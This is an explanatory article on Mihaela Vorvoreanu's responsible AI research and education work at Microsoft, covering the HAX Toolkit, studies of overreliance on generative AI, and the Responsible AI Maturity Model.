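# Mihaela Vorvoreanu on responsible AI education and practice at Microsoft

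## Her role and how Microsoft organises responsible AI training

Mihaela Vorvoreanu is a user experience (UX) researcher at Microsoft and a former university professor. UX covers the disciplines that study how people use a product and design it to fit them. Her field is responsible AI (RAI), the work of foreseeing, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system may do to users, bystanders and society. She directed UX research and RAI education at Aether, a Microsoft group that studies the ethics of AI and advises the company on it. She studies both the people who use AI products and those who build them, such as engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers.

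### Career and titles

Vorvoreanu spent more than fifteen years in academia before she joined Microsoft, developing and teaching programmes that combined communication, design and technology, according to *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), published by the Global Innovation Exchange. The Exchange is a University of Washington institute where she also teaches. Her last academic post before Microsoft was at Purdue University, where she created one of the first undergraduate programmes in UX design, according to her Microsoft staff profile. The profile doesn't include a founding date to check that claim against.

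At Microsoft she first worked on guidelines for human-AI interaction, which grew into the HAX Toolkit, the company's public guidelines and tools for designing AI features. She later worked on a maturity model, which describes the stages through which an organisation's responsible AI practice may develop. She told the Global Innovation Exchange that much of her work is finding out how the people who build AI work and what constrains them, so that guidance "fits into their workflows and their mindset". On this view, teaching responsible AI resembles designing a product, because both start with learning about the people who will use the result.

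Vorvoreanu's title has changed, and sources disagree about it. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* (Vorvoreanu, 2024), a talk for the Microsoft Research Forum on 3 September 2024, she appeared as Director of UX Research and Responsible AI Education at Aether, a title she had also held a year earlier. In May 2026 the Global Innovation Exchange introduced her as a principal applied scientist at Microsoft, and neither she nor her interviewer mentioned Aether. Her undated Microsoft profile still has the director title. None of these sources gives a date or reason for the change, so it is unclear whether she still works in Aether or is still in charge of any training.

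### What she means by responsible AI

Vorvoreanu told Arora (2023), in *Why UX Designers are the Driving Force Behind Responsible AI*, that responsible AI means "repeatedly asking" what could go wrong, who can be harmed, and how. The interview appeared on the website of Marvin, a maker of research software that her team used. Teams need to repeat the questions because a team that asks them only at the start will miss problems introduced by later design choices. Harm can also reach people who never chose to use the system, and she includes bystanders and society at large among those a team must consider.

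She calls the problem sociotechnical, meaning that it involves people and institutions as well as technology and that technical work alone cannot solve it. She gives the example of fairness. Before a data scientist can compute a fairness measure, someone must do user research to find out what fairness means for the product, who has a stake in it and what each party would accept.

These questions can lead Microsoft to withdraw a product, as it did with a service it had piloted to recognise people's emotional state or stress level. Vorvoreanu told Arora that Microsoft took the service off the market because it conflicted with the company's responsible AI principles and because research had found that such systems do not validly recognise actual emotions. The service could have misread someone's emotions, and the person harmed might have been the one being analysed rather than the customer using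 it.

Her questions help a team list possible harms, but they do not provide a way to rank those harms or a threshold at which a product becomes acceptable. The law does not supply that threshold either, because she expects responsible practice to go beyond legal requirements in many countries. Her commercial argument is narrower than her definition. "Responsible AI is good AI," she told the Global Innovation Exchange, reasoning that a company that harms too many customers will have nobody left to buy its product. This gives a company a reason to protect customers, but much less reason to protect bystanders who would never buy the product, unless the harm becomes public and damages the company's reputation.

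Microsoft starts from six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It first drafted them in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft explains some of them in a sentence each, saying that AI systems should be understandable (transparency), that they should engage people of all backgrounds (inclusiveness), and that people should answer for them (accountability). Like Vorvoreanu's questions, the principles are too general for an engineer to apply directly. Someone still has to decide what they require of a particular product, and two bodies at Microsoft have shared that work.

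### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Aether is the older of the two. Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. It brought together specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy from across the company, and its working groups investigated new problems, built tools and wrote guidance. In its early years it also reviewed individual cases. One working group proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, and a committee examined projects that met them. Some reviews led Microsoft to decline customers' projects or limit them.

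In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the case reviews. Under Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, the Office worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the six principles into requirements that product teams must follow. The Office also oversees compliance. Aether continued to do research and give advice. For example, it organised studies of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model months before their general release, and passed its guidance to the product teams. According to Microsoft's public course on AI governance, the company's senior leadership team makes the final decision on the hardest cases.

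A project goes to sensitive-use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could cause significant physical or psychological injury, seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. These criteria are a company-wide answer to "who can be harmed, and how". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the example of Copilot Health, a service that answers users' health questions. The product team, working with the Office, identified the risk that a user would leave out something important. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change what a safe answer is. The team therefore designed the service to ask follow-up questions.

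The Office was active in 2026. In that report, posted on 1 September, Microsoft counted more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. The company had also rewritten the Responsible AI Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams, and added a chapter on how it deploys other companies' AI applications.

Aether's position is harder to establish. Microsoft's 2025 report still listed Aether in the company's responsible AI community, alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses. The 2026 report does not name Aether. This is weak evidence that Aether has closed, since a transparency report need not list every group. But the Office now does some work that resembles Aether's later role. In 2025 it launched an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new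 capabilities, such as AI systems that operate a computer for the user, before formal policy covers them.

Microsoft closed a group called Ethics and Society, which is separate from Aether but easily confused with it. Mackie (2023), in *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for Responsible AI Efforts*, reported that Microsoft let seven of the group's members go and moved most of the team elsewhere in the company. Crampton defended the decision as a judgement about which structures best spread responsible AI practices through the company.

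### What is public about the training

According to Microsoft's course, the Office of Responsible AI is formally responsible for training all employees. Vorvoreanu's title indicates that Aether also handled responsible AI education, and Microsoft has not publicly explained how the two groups divided the work.

The course explains that Microsoft expects every employee to have a general understanding of the six principles, be ready to report sensitive uses, and ask a Responsible AI Champ when in doubt. Leaders in engineering and field teams nominate employees as champs, who advise their colleagues in addition to doing their full-time jobs. Champs raise awareness, help teams apply the required practices, advise leaders, pass difficult questions upwards and build a community of like-minded colleagues. Microsoft says their task is to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". The programme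 began in 2020 and has since added lead champs, division leads and accountable vice presidents above the champs. When Microsoft published its first transparency report in 2024, its responsible AI community had over 400 members, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training*.

The only course everyone at Microsoft must take is Trust Code, which teaches the company's standards of business conduct and includes responsible AI as one topic. Other training is optional or meant for particular roles, and in 2026 the company introduced role-specific learning paths. Some of the pressure to provide training comes from the European Union's AI Act, whose AI literacy requirements took effect in February 2025.

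| Training | Period | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Code | To 22 January 2025 | 99% of employees completed it | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Trust Code | Latest edition in the 2026 report | 99% of employees completed it | Microsoft, 2026 |
| AI/ML Learning Series | 2024 | 7 responsible AI sessions, 6,798 attendees in total | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Responsible AI event | Late 2024 | 22 sessions, 1,020 people attending live | Microsoft, 2025 |
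| Machine Learning, AI & Data Science programme | From January 2026 | Over 45 responsible AI sessions, more than 4,000 attendees in total | Microsoft, 2026 |
| Workshops on threats to AI agents | Year covered by the 2026 report | More than 3,000 engineers | Microsoft, 2026 |

The 99% figure is the most prominent but probably the least informative. Nearly everyone completes a compulsory course, so the figure could hardly rise if the teaching improved, and the course covers general ethics rather than responsible AI. The attendance totals are better evidence of interest because people chose to come, though they may count the same person several times. They also suggest a change in format, from about 970 people per session in the 2024 series to about 90 in the 2026 programme. Smaller sessions may allow more discussion, but these are different programmes and Microsoft does not compare them.

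Microsoft offered employees over 500 "AI-related" educational resources in 2025, a category broader than responsible AI. It also reports responsible AI training and knowledge-sharing for more than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers ("nearly 20,000" on the web page for its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*). This total includes people reached through outreach as well as training, and is not a count of Microsoft staff.

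All these figures measure how many people took part. In its 2026 report, Microsoft doesn't say whether it tested what employees knew before and after a course, or compared the products of trained and untrained teams. The closest measure of behaviour is the number of sensitive-use submissions, since the company expects every employee to report such uses. Nearly a quarter of all submissions since 2019 arrived in the latest twelve months. Better training could have contributed to that, but the growth in the number of AI products could have too. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, a category that has also grown quickly.

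Microsoft does not credit Vorvoreanu with Trust Code, the role-based learning paths or any of the sessions in the table, so they cannot be treated as a record of her own teaching. It has not published the content or results of the internal training she led. The closest public material is a tutorial and a webinar on the HAX Toolkit, which Microsoft features on her profile without saying who wrote them.

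## Designing AI around the people who use it

Vorvoreanu's case for UX starts from the fact that AI systems work with probabilities, so each will sometimes be wrong. Users then have to notice the error and recover from it. UX specialists are trained to study these moments and design for them. She told Arora that a company that leaves these specialists out leaves people's experience of AI "up to chance".

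She also thinks companies bring in UX staff too late. In her account, data scientists build something, realise they don't know "what shade of blue to pick" and only then ask for a designer. By then the team has usually settled questions that matter far more to users than colour, such as what data to collect and which errors to accept.

UX staff cannot do the work alone either. To explain a system's limits to its users, they need data scientists to tell them how often it fails and what kinds of mistakes it makes. In her fairness example, user researchers also have to work with data scientists to turn what they learn "into a number". If a tool ranks job applicants, for instance, applicants might want every group to have the same chance of an interview, while recruiters might care most about not overlooking qualified people. A data scientist can measure either, but a tool may do well on one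 measure and badly on the other. User research can reveal the disagreement, but somebody with authority still has to choose which measure to prioritize.

UX training also has gaps. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) reported that UX designers have trouble understanding AI models as a material to design with, which limits their ability to decide whether and how to use them. Vorvoreanu is also a UX specialist speaking largely to other UX specialists. In the interview and her 2024 talk, she never compares products that had UX staff from the start with products that did not.

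### The HAX Toolkit

The HAX Toolkit grew out of 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, product teams ran into new difficulties when they used the guidelines, so the researchers built more tools. Applying a guideline could change what data a team collected or how it trained a model, so teams saved work by bringing every discipline together early. The researchers therefore worked with more than 40 practitioners to develop the HAX Workbook, a planning guide for those meetings.

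Teams also struggled to choose among the many ways of applying a guideline, so the researchers distilled hundreds of examples from existing products into reusable patterns and published them as the HAX Design Library. The HAX Playbook lists common failures in products that process natural language, so that teams can plan for them before building anything expensive. Twelve UX practitioners gave feedback on the Playbook. Microsoft's *Hands-on tools for building effective human-AI experiences* suggests learning the guidelines first, then planning with the Workbook, designing with the Library and prototyping with the Playbook.

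Saleema Amershi led the research behind the guidelines, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, and Vorvoreanu was one of thirteen authors. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) began with 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and academic papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped any that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these guidelines in 13 AI products or features. Afterwards the team merged, split and cut guidelines until it had 18.

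The main test involved 49 people with experience in human-computer interaction, most of them recruited at one large software company. Each examined a feature of a familiar product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The 20 products came from ten categories, including email, online shopping and voice assistants. After the researchers removed duplicates and misreadings, 785 responses remained: 313 applications of the guidelines, 277 violations, 89 examples rated neutral, and 106 judgments that a guideline was irrelevant. The team then reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

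This is good evidence that practitioners could understand the guidelines and recognise them in the products of the time. The study did not test whether people make better decisions when a product follows the guidelines, and it predates today's chat assistants.

Vorvoreanu links three of the guidelines to reliance:

- Guideline 1 is to make clear what the system can do. One activity tracker did this by listing everything it measured.
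- Guideline 2 is to make clear how well the system can do it, including how often it may be wrong. A music service hinted at this with the phrase "we think you'll like".
- Guideline 11 is to make clear why the system did what it did. One navigation app labelled its suggestion as the fastest route, whereas another called its route the "best" without giving a reason.

Products commonly followed Guideline 1 but broke some others, including Guidelines 2 and 11, more often than they followed them. In other words, companies were more willing to advertise what a system could do than to disclose how often it failed. Participants sometimes confused these three guidelines, and even after the rewording, five of the 11 experts had difficulty telling Guidelines 1 and 2 apart.

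### Appropriate reliance

An assistant's mistake usually does harm when somebody acts on it, and much of Vorvoreanu's later research is about how people decide whether to act on AI output. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong or incomplete. Overreliance is accepting wrong or incomplete output, and underreliance is ignoring output that would have been useful.

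In *UX Matters*, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe an imagined hospital, inspired by true events, where some clinicians resist a system that recommends treatments because it adds to their workload. Others accept its recommendations even when they are wrong, and the resulting errors harm patients, especially women, for whom the system performs worse.

Vorvoreanu has reviewed the research on this problem twice with Samir Passi, a user researcher at Microsoft. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, covered about 60 papers and pointed out that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. That defence offers little protection if users accept whatever they see. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, covered about 50 more papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

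According to the 2024 review, researchers can measure reliance by the percentage of correct outputs that users agree with and the percentage of incorrect outputs that they disagree with. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. A user who agrees with 76 of the correct answers and disagrees with 5 of the 20 incorrect ones scores 95% and 25%. That user has made the right decision 81 times, one more than someone who agreed with every answer.

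The calculation works only if the researcher knows the right answer and each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. With generated text, often neither condition holds. Passi and colleagues therefore favour Fok and Weld's (2023) alternative, which is to judge the user's strategy. A person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has relied on it appropriately, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is fairer to users, but it requires them to know how good the system is at the task, which products should make clear under Guideline 2.

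### Three barriers and her responses

In 2024 Vorvoreanu led a group from across Microsoft that worked on how people rely on generative AI, particularly the company's Copilot assistant. Microsoft's *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative* (2024) lists dozens of participating researchers and practitioners. In her September talk, Vorvoreanu described three barriers her team found in internal research. She gave no sample sizes or methods, so the talk is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

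Most people, including advanced users, have a poor understanding of how generative AI works and tend to think of it as web search. Vorvoreanu proposes teaching them while they use the product, following Guidelines 1, 2 and 11. A company could do this with an introductory screen or a short message while the user waits for an answer.

She had suggested a blunter correction a year earlier. According to the hosts' notes for the Cohere Podcast (2023), she asked listeners to think of large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in assistants such as Copilot, as "systems of fabrication" and not only as systems for retrieving information. The word fits because LLMs compose their true answers as well as their false ones, whereas "hallucination", the usual term for a false answer, suggests that something unusual happened in the model when it went wrong. But "fabrication" also means lying in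 everyday English, and a user who hears it that way may reject good answers. "Fabrication" is also less apt for assistants that look up documents before they write, since part of their work is retrieval.

People are also reluctant to check AI output. Many products carry a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, which Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker strategy". She considers this partly useful because people seem to have learned the message. But she objects that the notice doesn't mention that content might be incomplete, so users may never wonder what is missing. She would rather alert users when checking matters, for example by highlighting uncertain passages or expressing doubt in words.

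Other research supports her view of users. Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Lev Tankelevitch of Microsoft Research said in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. That is sensible if they have judged the stakes correctly, but a notice beside every answer does not help them do so.

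Even a willing user may find checking difficult. Most products cite sources the way a research paper does, and Vorvoreanu argues that this format can make an answer seem more rigorous than it is, so people are less likely to check it. To reduce the effort of checking, she wants designers to show how an answer relates to its sources, so that users can spot discrepancies and gaps. She also suggests having the model criticise its own answer or ask questions that make the user think. She cites Eric Horvitz and Abigail Sellen's observation that generative AI requires from ordinary people a level of vigilance that society once expected only of professionals such as airline pilots.

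In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2025), Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues derived three UX goals from barriers they had seen in several studies. The goals are to help users form realistic mental models, signal when to verify, and make verification easier. They became the core of Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams.

### A missing contract clause

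An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A shop owner asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's contract. The summary correctly gives the price, delivery dates and one-year term, but omits a clause that renews the contract for two more years unless she gives notice 90 days before the term ends.

| Design measure | What the owner sees | Would it reveal the omission? |
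|---|---|---|
| General warning | A notice that AI content might be incorrect | No. Everything in the summary is correct |
| Source citations | A link from each sentence to a clause | No. Every link checks out, which may increase her trust |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Shading on parts of the summary | No. The missing clause has no words to shade |
| Specific notice, following Guidelines 1 and 2 | A warning that summaries can omit terms, with advice to check renewal and cancellation | Only if she follows the advice |
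| Question beside the summary | "What happens when the first year ends?" | Only if she looks for the answer |
| AI critique | A list of important terms missing from the summary | Yes, if the critique includes the clause |
| Coverage view | The full contract, with the passages behind the summary greyed out | Yes, if she reads what is left |

The coverage view has an advantage over the critique because the model doesn't have to recognise its own omission. It would work less well on a 60-page contract, where the owner would still have to read most of the text. A product team could find out which works better by giving users contracts with known omissions and recording how many they catch and how long they take.

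### Measures that backfire

Such tests are necessary because measures against overreliance can increase it, a finding Vorvoreanu repeats in her talk and reports. The experiments in the 2024 review had mixed results. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people caught 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when they also saw the model's critique of its own work. But noticing more mistakes can also lower people's opinion of the output and lead them to rely on it too little.

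Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people background information from outside the model, and agreement with wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%. But the information also made people more confident when their own judgement was wrong. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), people used an LLM to research cars. Highlighting the words the model had given a low probability more than doubled people's accuracy, especially where the model was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tried the same technique with programmers and found no significant benefit. Highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit did help them, perhaps because it showed them what to do next.

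Vorvoreanu co-wrote a 2024 study with Sunnie Kim and others on AI systems that express uncertainty in words. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and could also slow people down and lower their confidence in the system. The method depends on the model expressing uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and Passi and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated confidence did not match their accuracy. They advise teams to choose a few measures against overreliance and test them on real users, because using them all at once would add to users' mental load.

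A newer experiment complicates two pieces of her advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched people answer factual questions with an LLM and then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. The explanations were supporting details for an answer, not accounts of how the system had produced it, so the result does not refute Guideline 11. It does suggest that a product can follow the spirit of the guideline and make overreliance worse. Explanations seem to help most when they are much easier to check than the task is to do, or when more is at stake, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

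In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the product provided sources. This counts against the strong version of Vorvoreanu's criticism, that citations discourage checking. A source can settle a factual question, but her concern may still hold for other kinds of task. The shop owner, for example, could follow every citation in her summary and learn nothing about the renewal clause.

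### Newer systems and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones, but better models do not necessarily make the problem easier. Microsoft warns in its framework that rare mistakes may be harder to detect and can still have a high impact. A person who has read 200 accurate summaries has little reason to examine the next one closely.

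Two 2026 studies suggest that checking remains a large part of the work, at least for specialists. For one of them, *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, researchers interviewed experts who assess whether findings from animals will carry over to human medicine. The experts had encountered invented publications and inaccurate summaries, and AI had shifted their effort from finding studies to verifying them. One expert stopped using AI to find literature. This may have been under-reliance, but interviews cannot establish how good the tool was. Another never relied on just one AI tool for fear of missing relevant studies, a precaution that needs no change to the interface.

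*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a test in which five AI tools searched for the 102 articles in a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The researchers concluded that the tools could help with a review but could not yet write one alone, and recommended checking the tools' work at every step. The researchers could see what a tool had missed because they already had the full list, which an ordinary user would not have. Checking every step is also close to the pilot's vigilance that Vorvoreanu hoped to spare people.

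Some forms of reliance do not fit her definition well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) extends the term "overreliance" to people who depend too much on an LLM for emotional support, relationship advice or companionship. Such conversations may have no correct output to accept, so neither of the two percentages can measure what has gone wrong.

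AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user, raise a more practical problem. Suppose the shop owner's assistant also signs the contract. A coverage view is little use to her after that, so the assistant would have to ask before signing. One such pause is easy to design, but an agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and a user who has to approve each one may soon approve without reading. According to Microsoft's framework, the risk is higher when AI can act without giving the user a chance to review. The framework covers content based on a reliable source, such as a database or search results, but does not cover how a person should check a long chain of actions that has no such source.

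## What a company needs besides training

A designer who knows how to reduce overreliance still needs time to test the design, colleagues willing to change the product and a manager who will accept a later launch. Training provides none of these. Amy Heger, Samir Passi and Vorvoreanu made this complaint in the title of a short paper on organisational culture, "All the tools, none of the motivation". The paper was on the programme of *Cultures in AI/AI in Culture*, a workshop held on 9 December 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers asked for position papers of two or three pages and did not count them as refereed publications.

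Five months later the three published a much longer treatment with three other colleagues, *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023). It breaks an organisation's practice into 24 dimensions, such as the quality of its tools or how early its teams start thinking about harm. Each dimension has five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realising and leading. A company at level 1 for policy has no internal responsible AI policy, while one at level 5 has a policy so advanced that it influences outside standards and laws.

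### How the model works

The dimensions form a pyramid with three layers:

- Organisational foundations, at the bottom, has five dimensions: leadership and culture, policy, compliance processes, knowledge resources, and tools.
- Team approach, in the middle, has ten. They cover whether teams value the work, when they start it, and how well different disciplines work together.
- RAI practice, at the top, has nine. They include finding, measuring and reducing risks, being open about a system's limits, and protecting privacy.

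Each layer of the pyramid depends on those below it. To measure whether a hiring tool treats groups of applicants equally (practice), a data scientist and a user researcher must agree on what equal treatment means (team approach), and somebody must have paid for representative data (foundations). Vorvoreanu and colleagues also expect some influence to run down the pyramid, as practitioners who do the work well change their teams and organisations.

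The team built the model in two stages. It first held 47 interviews with responsible AI specialists, from inside and outside Microsoft, and with practitioners on product teams. Interviewees described practices they had seen and said which seemed more or less mature, and the team drafted the dimensions from their answers. It then checked the dimensions and wrote the levels with 56 experts inside Microsoft, through 23 focus groups, 17 more interviews and written comments. The project had 90 participants in all, so some people took part in both stages.

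The model is therefore a careful record of what experienced people believe about their own field. Most of the detail comes from one very large company, with specialists, compliance staff and in-house tools that a small company may never have. Vorvoreanu and colleagues partly allow for this. They call level 5 "highly aspirational", expect most organisations to be at the lower levels, and say that the top level may not suit everyone.

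### What counts as good training

Training belongs to the Knowledge resources dimension, which also covers access to experts. Vorvoreanu and colleagues consider it fundamental to progress in almost every other dimension.

| Level | Training and guidance | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | Little or no training that fits the organisation's needs; much knowledge is undocumented | Limited access |
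| 2. Emerging | The same as level 1 | Teams can reach some experts, but not enough; pockets of expertise start to form from the bottom up |
| 3. Developing | Some knowledge is in training materials, but they are incomplete, too generic, or hard to understand or apply | Teams can reach in-house experts |
| 4. Realising | Effective training, such as case studies and workshops across disciplines, and an up-to-date library of practical guidance | Experts belong to a recognised outside community |
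| 5. Leading | The organisation turns its own lessons into knowledge that others can use | Experts share their work publicly, for example at conferences |

Generic training reaches no higher than level 3 because people cannot act on it. An engineer building a tool to rank job applicants may finish a course on why AI should be fair without knowing which groups to compare, which measure to use, or whom to ask when two measures conflict. She could answer some of those questions by examining an earlier hiring product in a workshop with a user researcher and a lawyer. Completion rates, like the 99% that Microsoft reports for its compulsory course, are not among the criteria at any level, so a company could put every employee through the generic course and remain at level 3.

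Level 4 requires "effective" training, but the criteria do not include a way to tell whether training is effective. Other companies had the same problem. At a June 2022 session of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, most of the organisations represented already trained their employees, but how to measure the results was still an open question.

### Why collaboration needs leaders

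Vorvoreanu and colleagues call collaboration the "core driver" of maturity, a theme they found across all 90 participants. They reason that responsible AI involves many trade-offs, and that a team can't weigh one that none of its members has noticed. A data scientist may know that an assistant gives better answers when it stores users' medical histories, but it may take a user researcher to discover that people would stop using the assistant if they knew.

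Bringing these people together is only a start. At level 3 for collaboration within teams, people from all the disciplines are present but some go unheard, and they don't make decisions together until level 4. They may also misunderstand each other, since a "feature" is an input to a model for a data scientist but something the product does for a designer. Responsible AI specialists can make matters worse by promising to make a system fair in a week, or by raising so many concerns that the team gives up. Teachers of the subject should be wary of this too, because listing more risks can lead people to do less about them.

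The emphasis on collaboration may partly reflect who did the research. A UX research and education group developed the model, and two of the model's dimensions are about UX: how other disciplines see it, and how well its practitioners understand AI. No other discipline within product teams, such as engineering or data science, has its own dimensions.

Collaboration also takes working hours, which teams often do not control, so it depends on leadership. At level 2 for leadership and culture, a company has announced its principles, but executives give the work no budget or staff, managers leave no time for it, and a few passionate individuals do whatever gets done. At level 3 there is some money, and the enthusiasm has spread to whole teams in a few parts of the company, but managers still cite shipping deadlines when they put the work off. Level 4 requires long-term funding and rewards for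 at least some teams. At level 5 the company will not release a product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks.

In the model, grassroots effort is a feature of the early levels. Vorvoreanu and colleagues argue that senior leaders are often the only people who can start progress on the foundations. An engineer may persuade her team to test for bias, but she cannot hire a specialist or change what the company rewards with promotion. If she leaves, the testing may stop. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that people who raise ethical issues at technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds.

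Leaders also need their teams to believe in the work. Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn that without that belief, a company may have every policy, course and tool it needs and still make little progress. A company can require a team to fill in an impact assessment, but a team that resents the form will do the minimum.

### An invented company

Suppose a company sells hiring software. It is at level 2 for leadership because its executives have published principles but set aside no money or time. It is at level 3 for both training and tools because a few enthusiasts wrote a general course, answer colleagues' questions and set up a free fairness toolkit, though the toolkit does not fit into the engineers' usual workflow. It is at level 2 for its teams' belief in the work because most engineers see the work as a burden on their time.

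Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against averaging the levels, which here would give 2.5. The levels are not equal steps, since moving beyond levels 1 and 2 often means creating a process from nothing, whereas later progress may only mean formalising one that exists. The dimensions are not equally important either, and a top score for tools helps a company less than a top score for leadership.

A competitor with the scores reversed (leadership 3, training 2, tools 2, belief 3) would also average 2.5, but it would be in a better position. Its executives have begun to fund the work and its teams see some value in it, so employees would probably be willing to learn from a better course. Engineers at the first company might click through the same course without taking it seriously.

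The model implies that the first company should start with leadership. It might use the planning workshop that Microsoft recommends on the model's web page. In the workshop, people from different parts of a business choose a few dimensions, set a target level for a period such as six months, and list the steps needed to reach it. To reach level 3, the executives could fund bias testing for one product and count the enthusiasts' hours as part of their jobs. Level 4 would have to wait, because a company should meet all the criteria of one level before moving to the next. The engineers might come to value the testing once it had caught a fault that customers would have noticed, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

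The executives might not accept the diagnosis. Because they have published their principles, they could rate the company at level 4 while their staff rate it at level 2. Vorvoreanu and colleagues recommend that both groups score every dimension and treat disagreement as a sign of room to improve. This is sensible advice if the executives agree to take part, but those at a level 1 or 2 company are the least likely to agree.

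### Whether higher levels reduce harm

Moving the hiring company up the scale might not make its software less harmful to applicants. The research behind the 2023 model does not show whether it would, because the team collected opinions about which practices were mature and did not compare those opinions with records of harm. Vorvoreanu and colleagues planned to pilot the model with teams inside Microsoft, but the model's web page now offers workshop materials and no pilot results.

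A peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model*, appeared at a 2025 conference on computer-supported cooperative work. It keeps the 24 dimensions, three layers and 90 participants, but its abstract calls the framework "an initial step towards a RAI maturity model", whereas the 2023 report already used that name. The more modest description suits the evidence, because interviews can identify the factors that experts think matter, but a scale from worse to better also implies that organisations higher up get better results. The abstract reports that the factors depend on one another, that collaboration matters and that teams should start early, but it reports no link between higher levels and fewer harms.

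Pilots outside Microsoft are possible. *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) presents a case study from Portugal. But a pilot that asks only whether managers found a model useful would not answer the question about harm. Counting reported incidents could give the wrong answer, since a company that monitors its products well will find more problems than one that doesn't. In a fairer test, outsiders would run the same checks on products from teams at different levels, without knowing the teams' scores.

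### Evidence from other companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on whether Vorvoreanu's group identified the right obstacles. It reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 found the available guidance and tools too abstract for real projects.

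These totals fit the model well, but they count papers rather than companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI may be unusually frustrated by it. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is also not fully independent of Microsoft, because five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research and it covers some studies by Heger and Passi. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of RAI*, which draws on interviews about Swiss organisations, found a similar mix of obstacles, including tight finances, cultural resistance and technical difficulty.

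Deng and colleagues found that awareness of fairness has grown faster than skill. Developers in early studies had often never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Recent participants usually know that it matters, but many still do not know what to do about it. In a 2022 study, some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, which does little if other details, such as a career break, reveal it. In a 2023 study, many ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and then used the results to defend their model. A course that only raised awareness would not have prevented either mistake, which supports the model's distinction between levels 3 and 4.

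Practitioners may learn some of the skills they lack outside formal courses. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, documented practitioners learning through mentors, peers and communities of practice, and urged companies to invest in these. This learning also takes paid hours, so it too depends on leadership.

The toolkit example shows that tools can do damage when training lags behind, yet adoption has grown. Before 2022 many practitioners had never heard of the public fairness toolkits, but since 2023 studies have found teams using and adapting them. Many tools test only a model's output and give little help with earlier choices, such as what data to collect. It is also unclear how effective the tools are. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluations focus on whether a tool is easy to use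 and fits practitioners' existing work, neither of which shows that it makes a product less biased.

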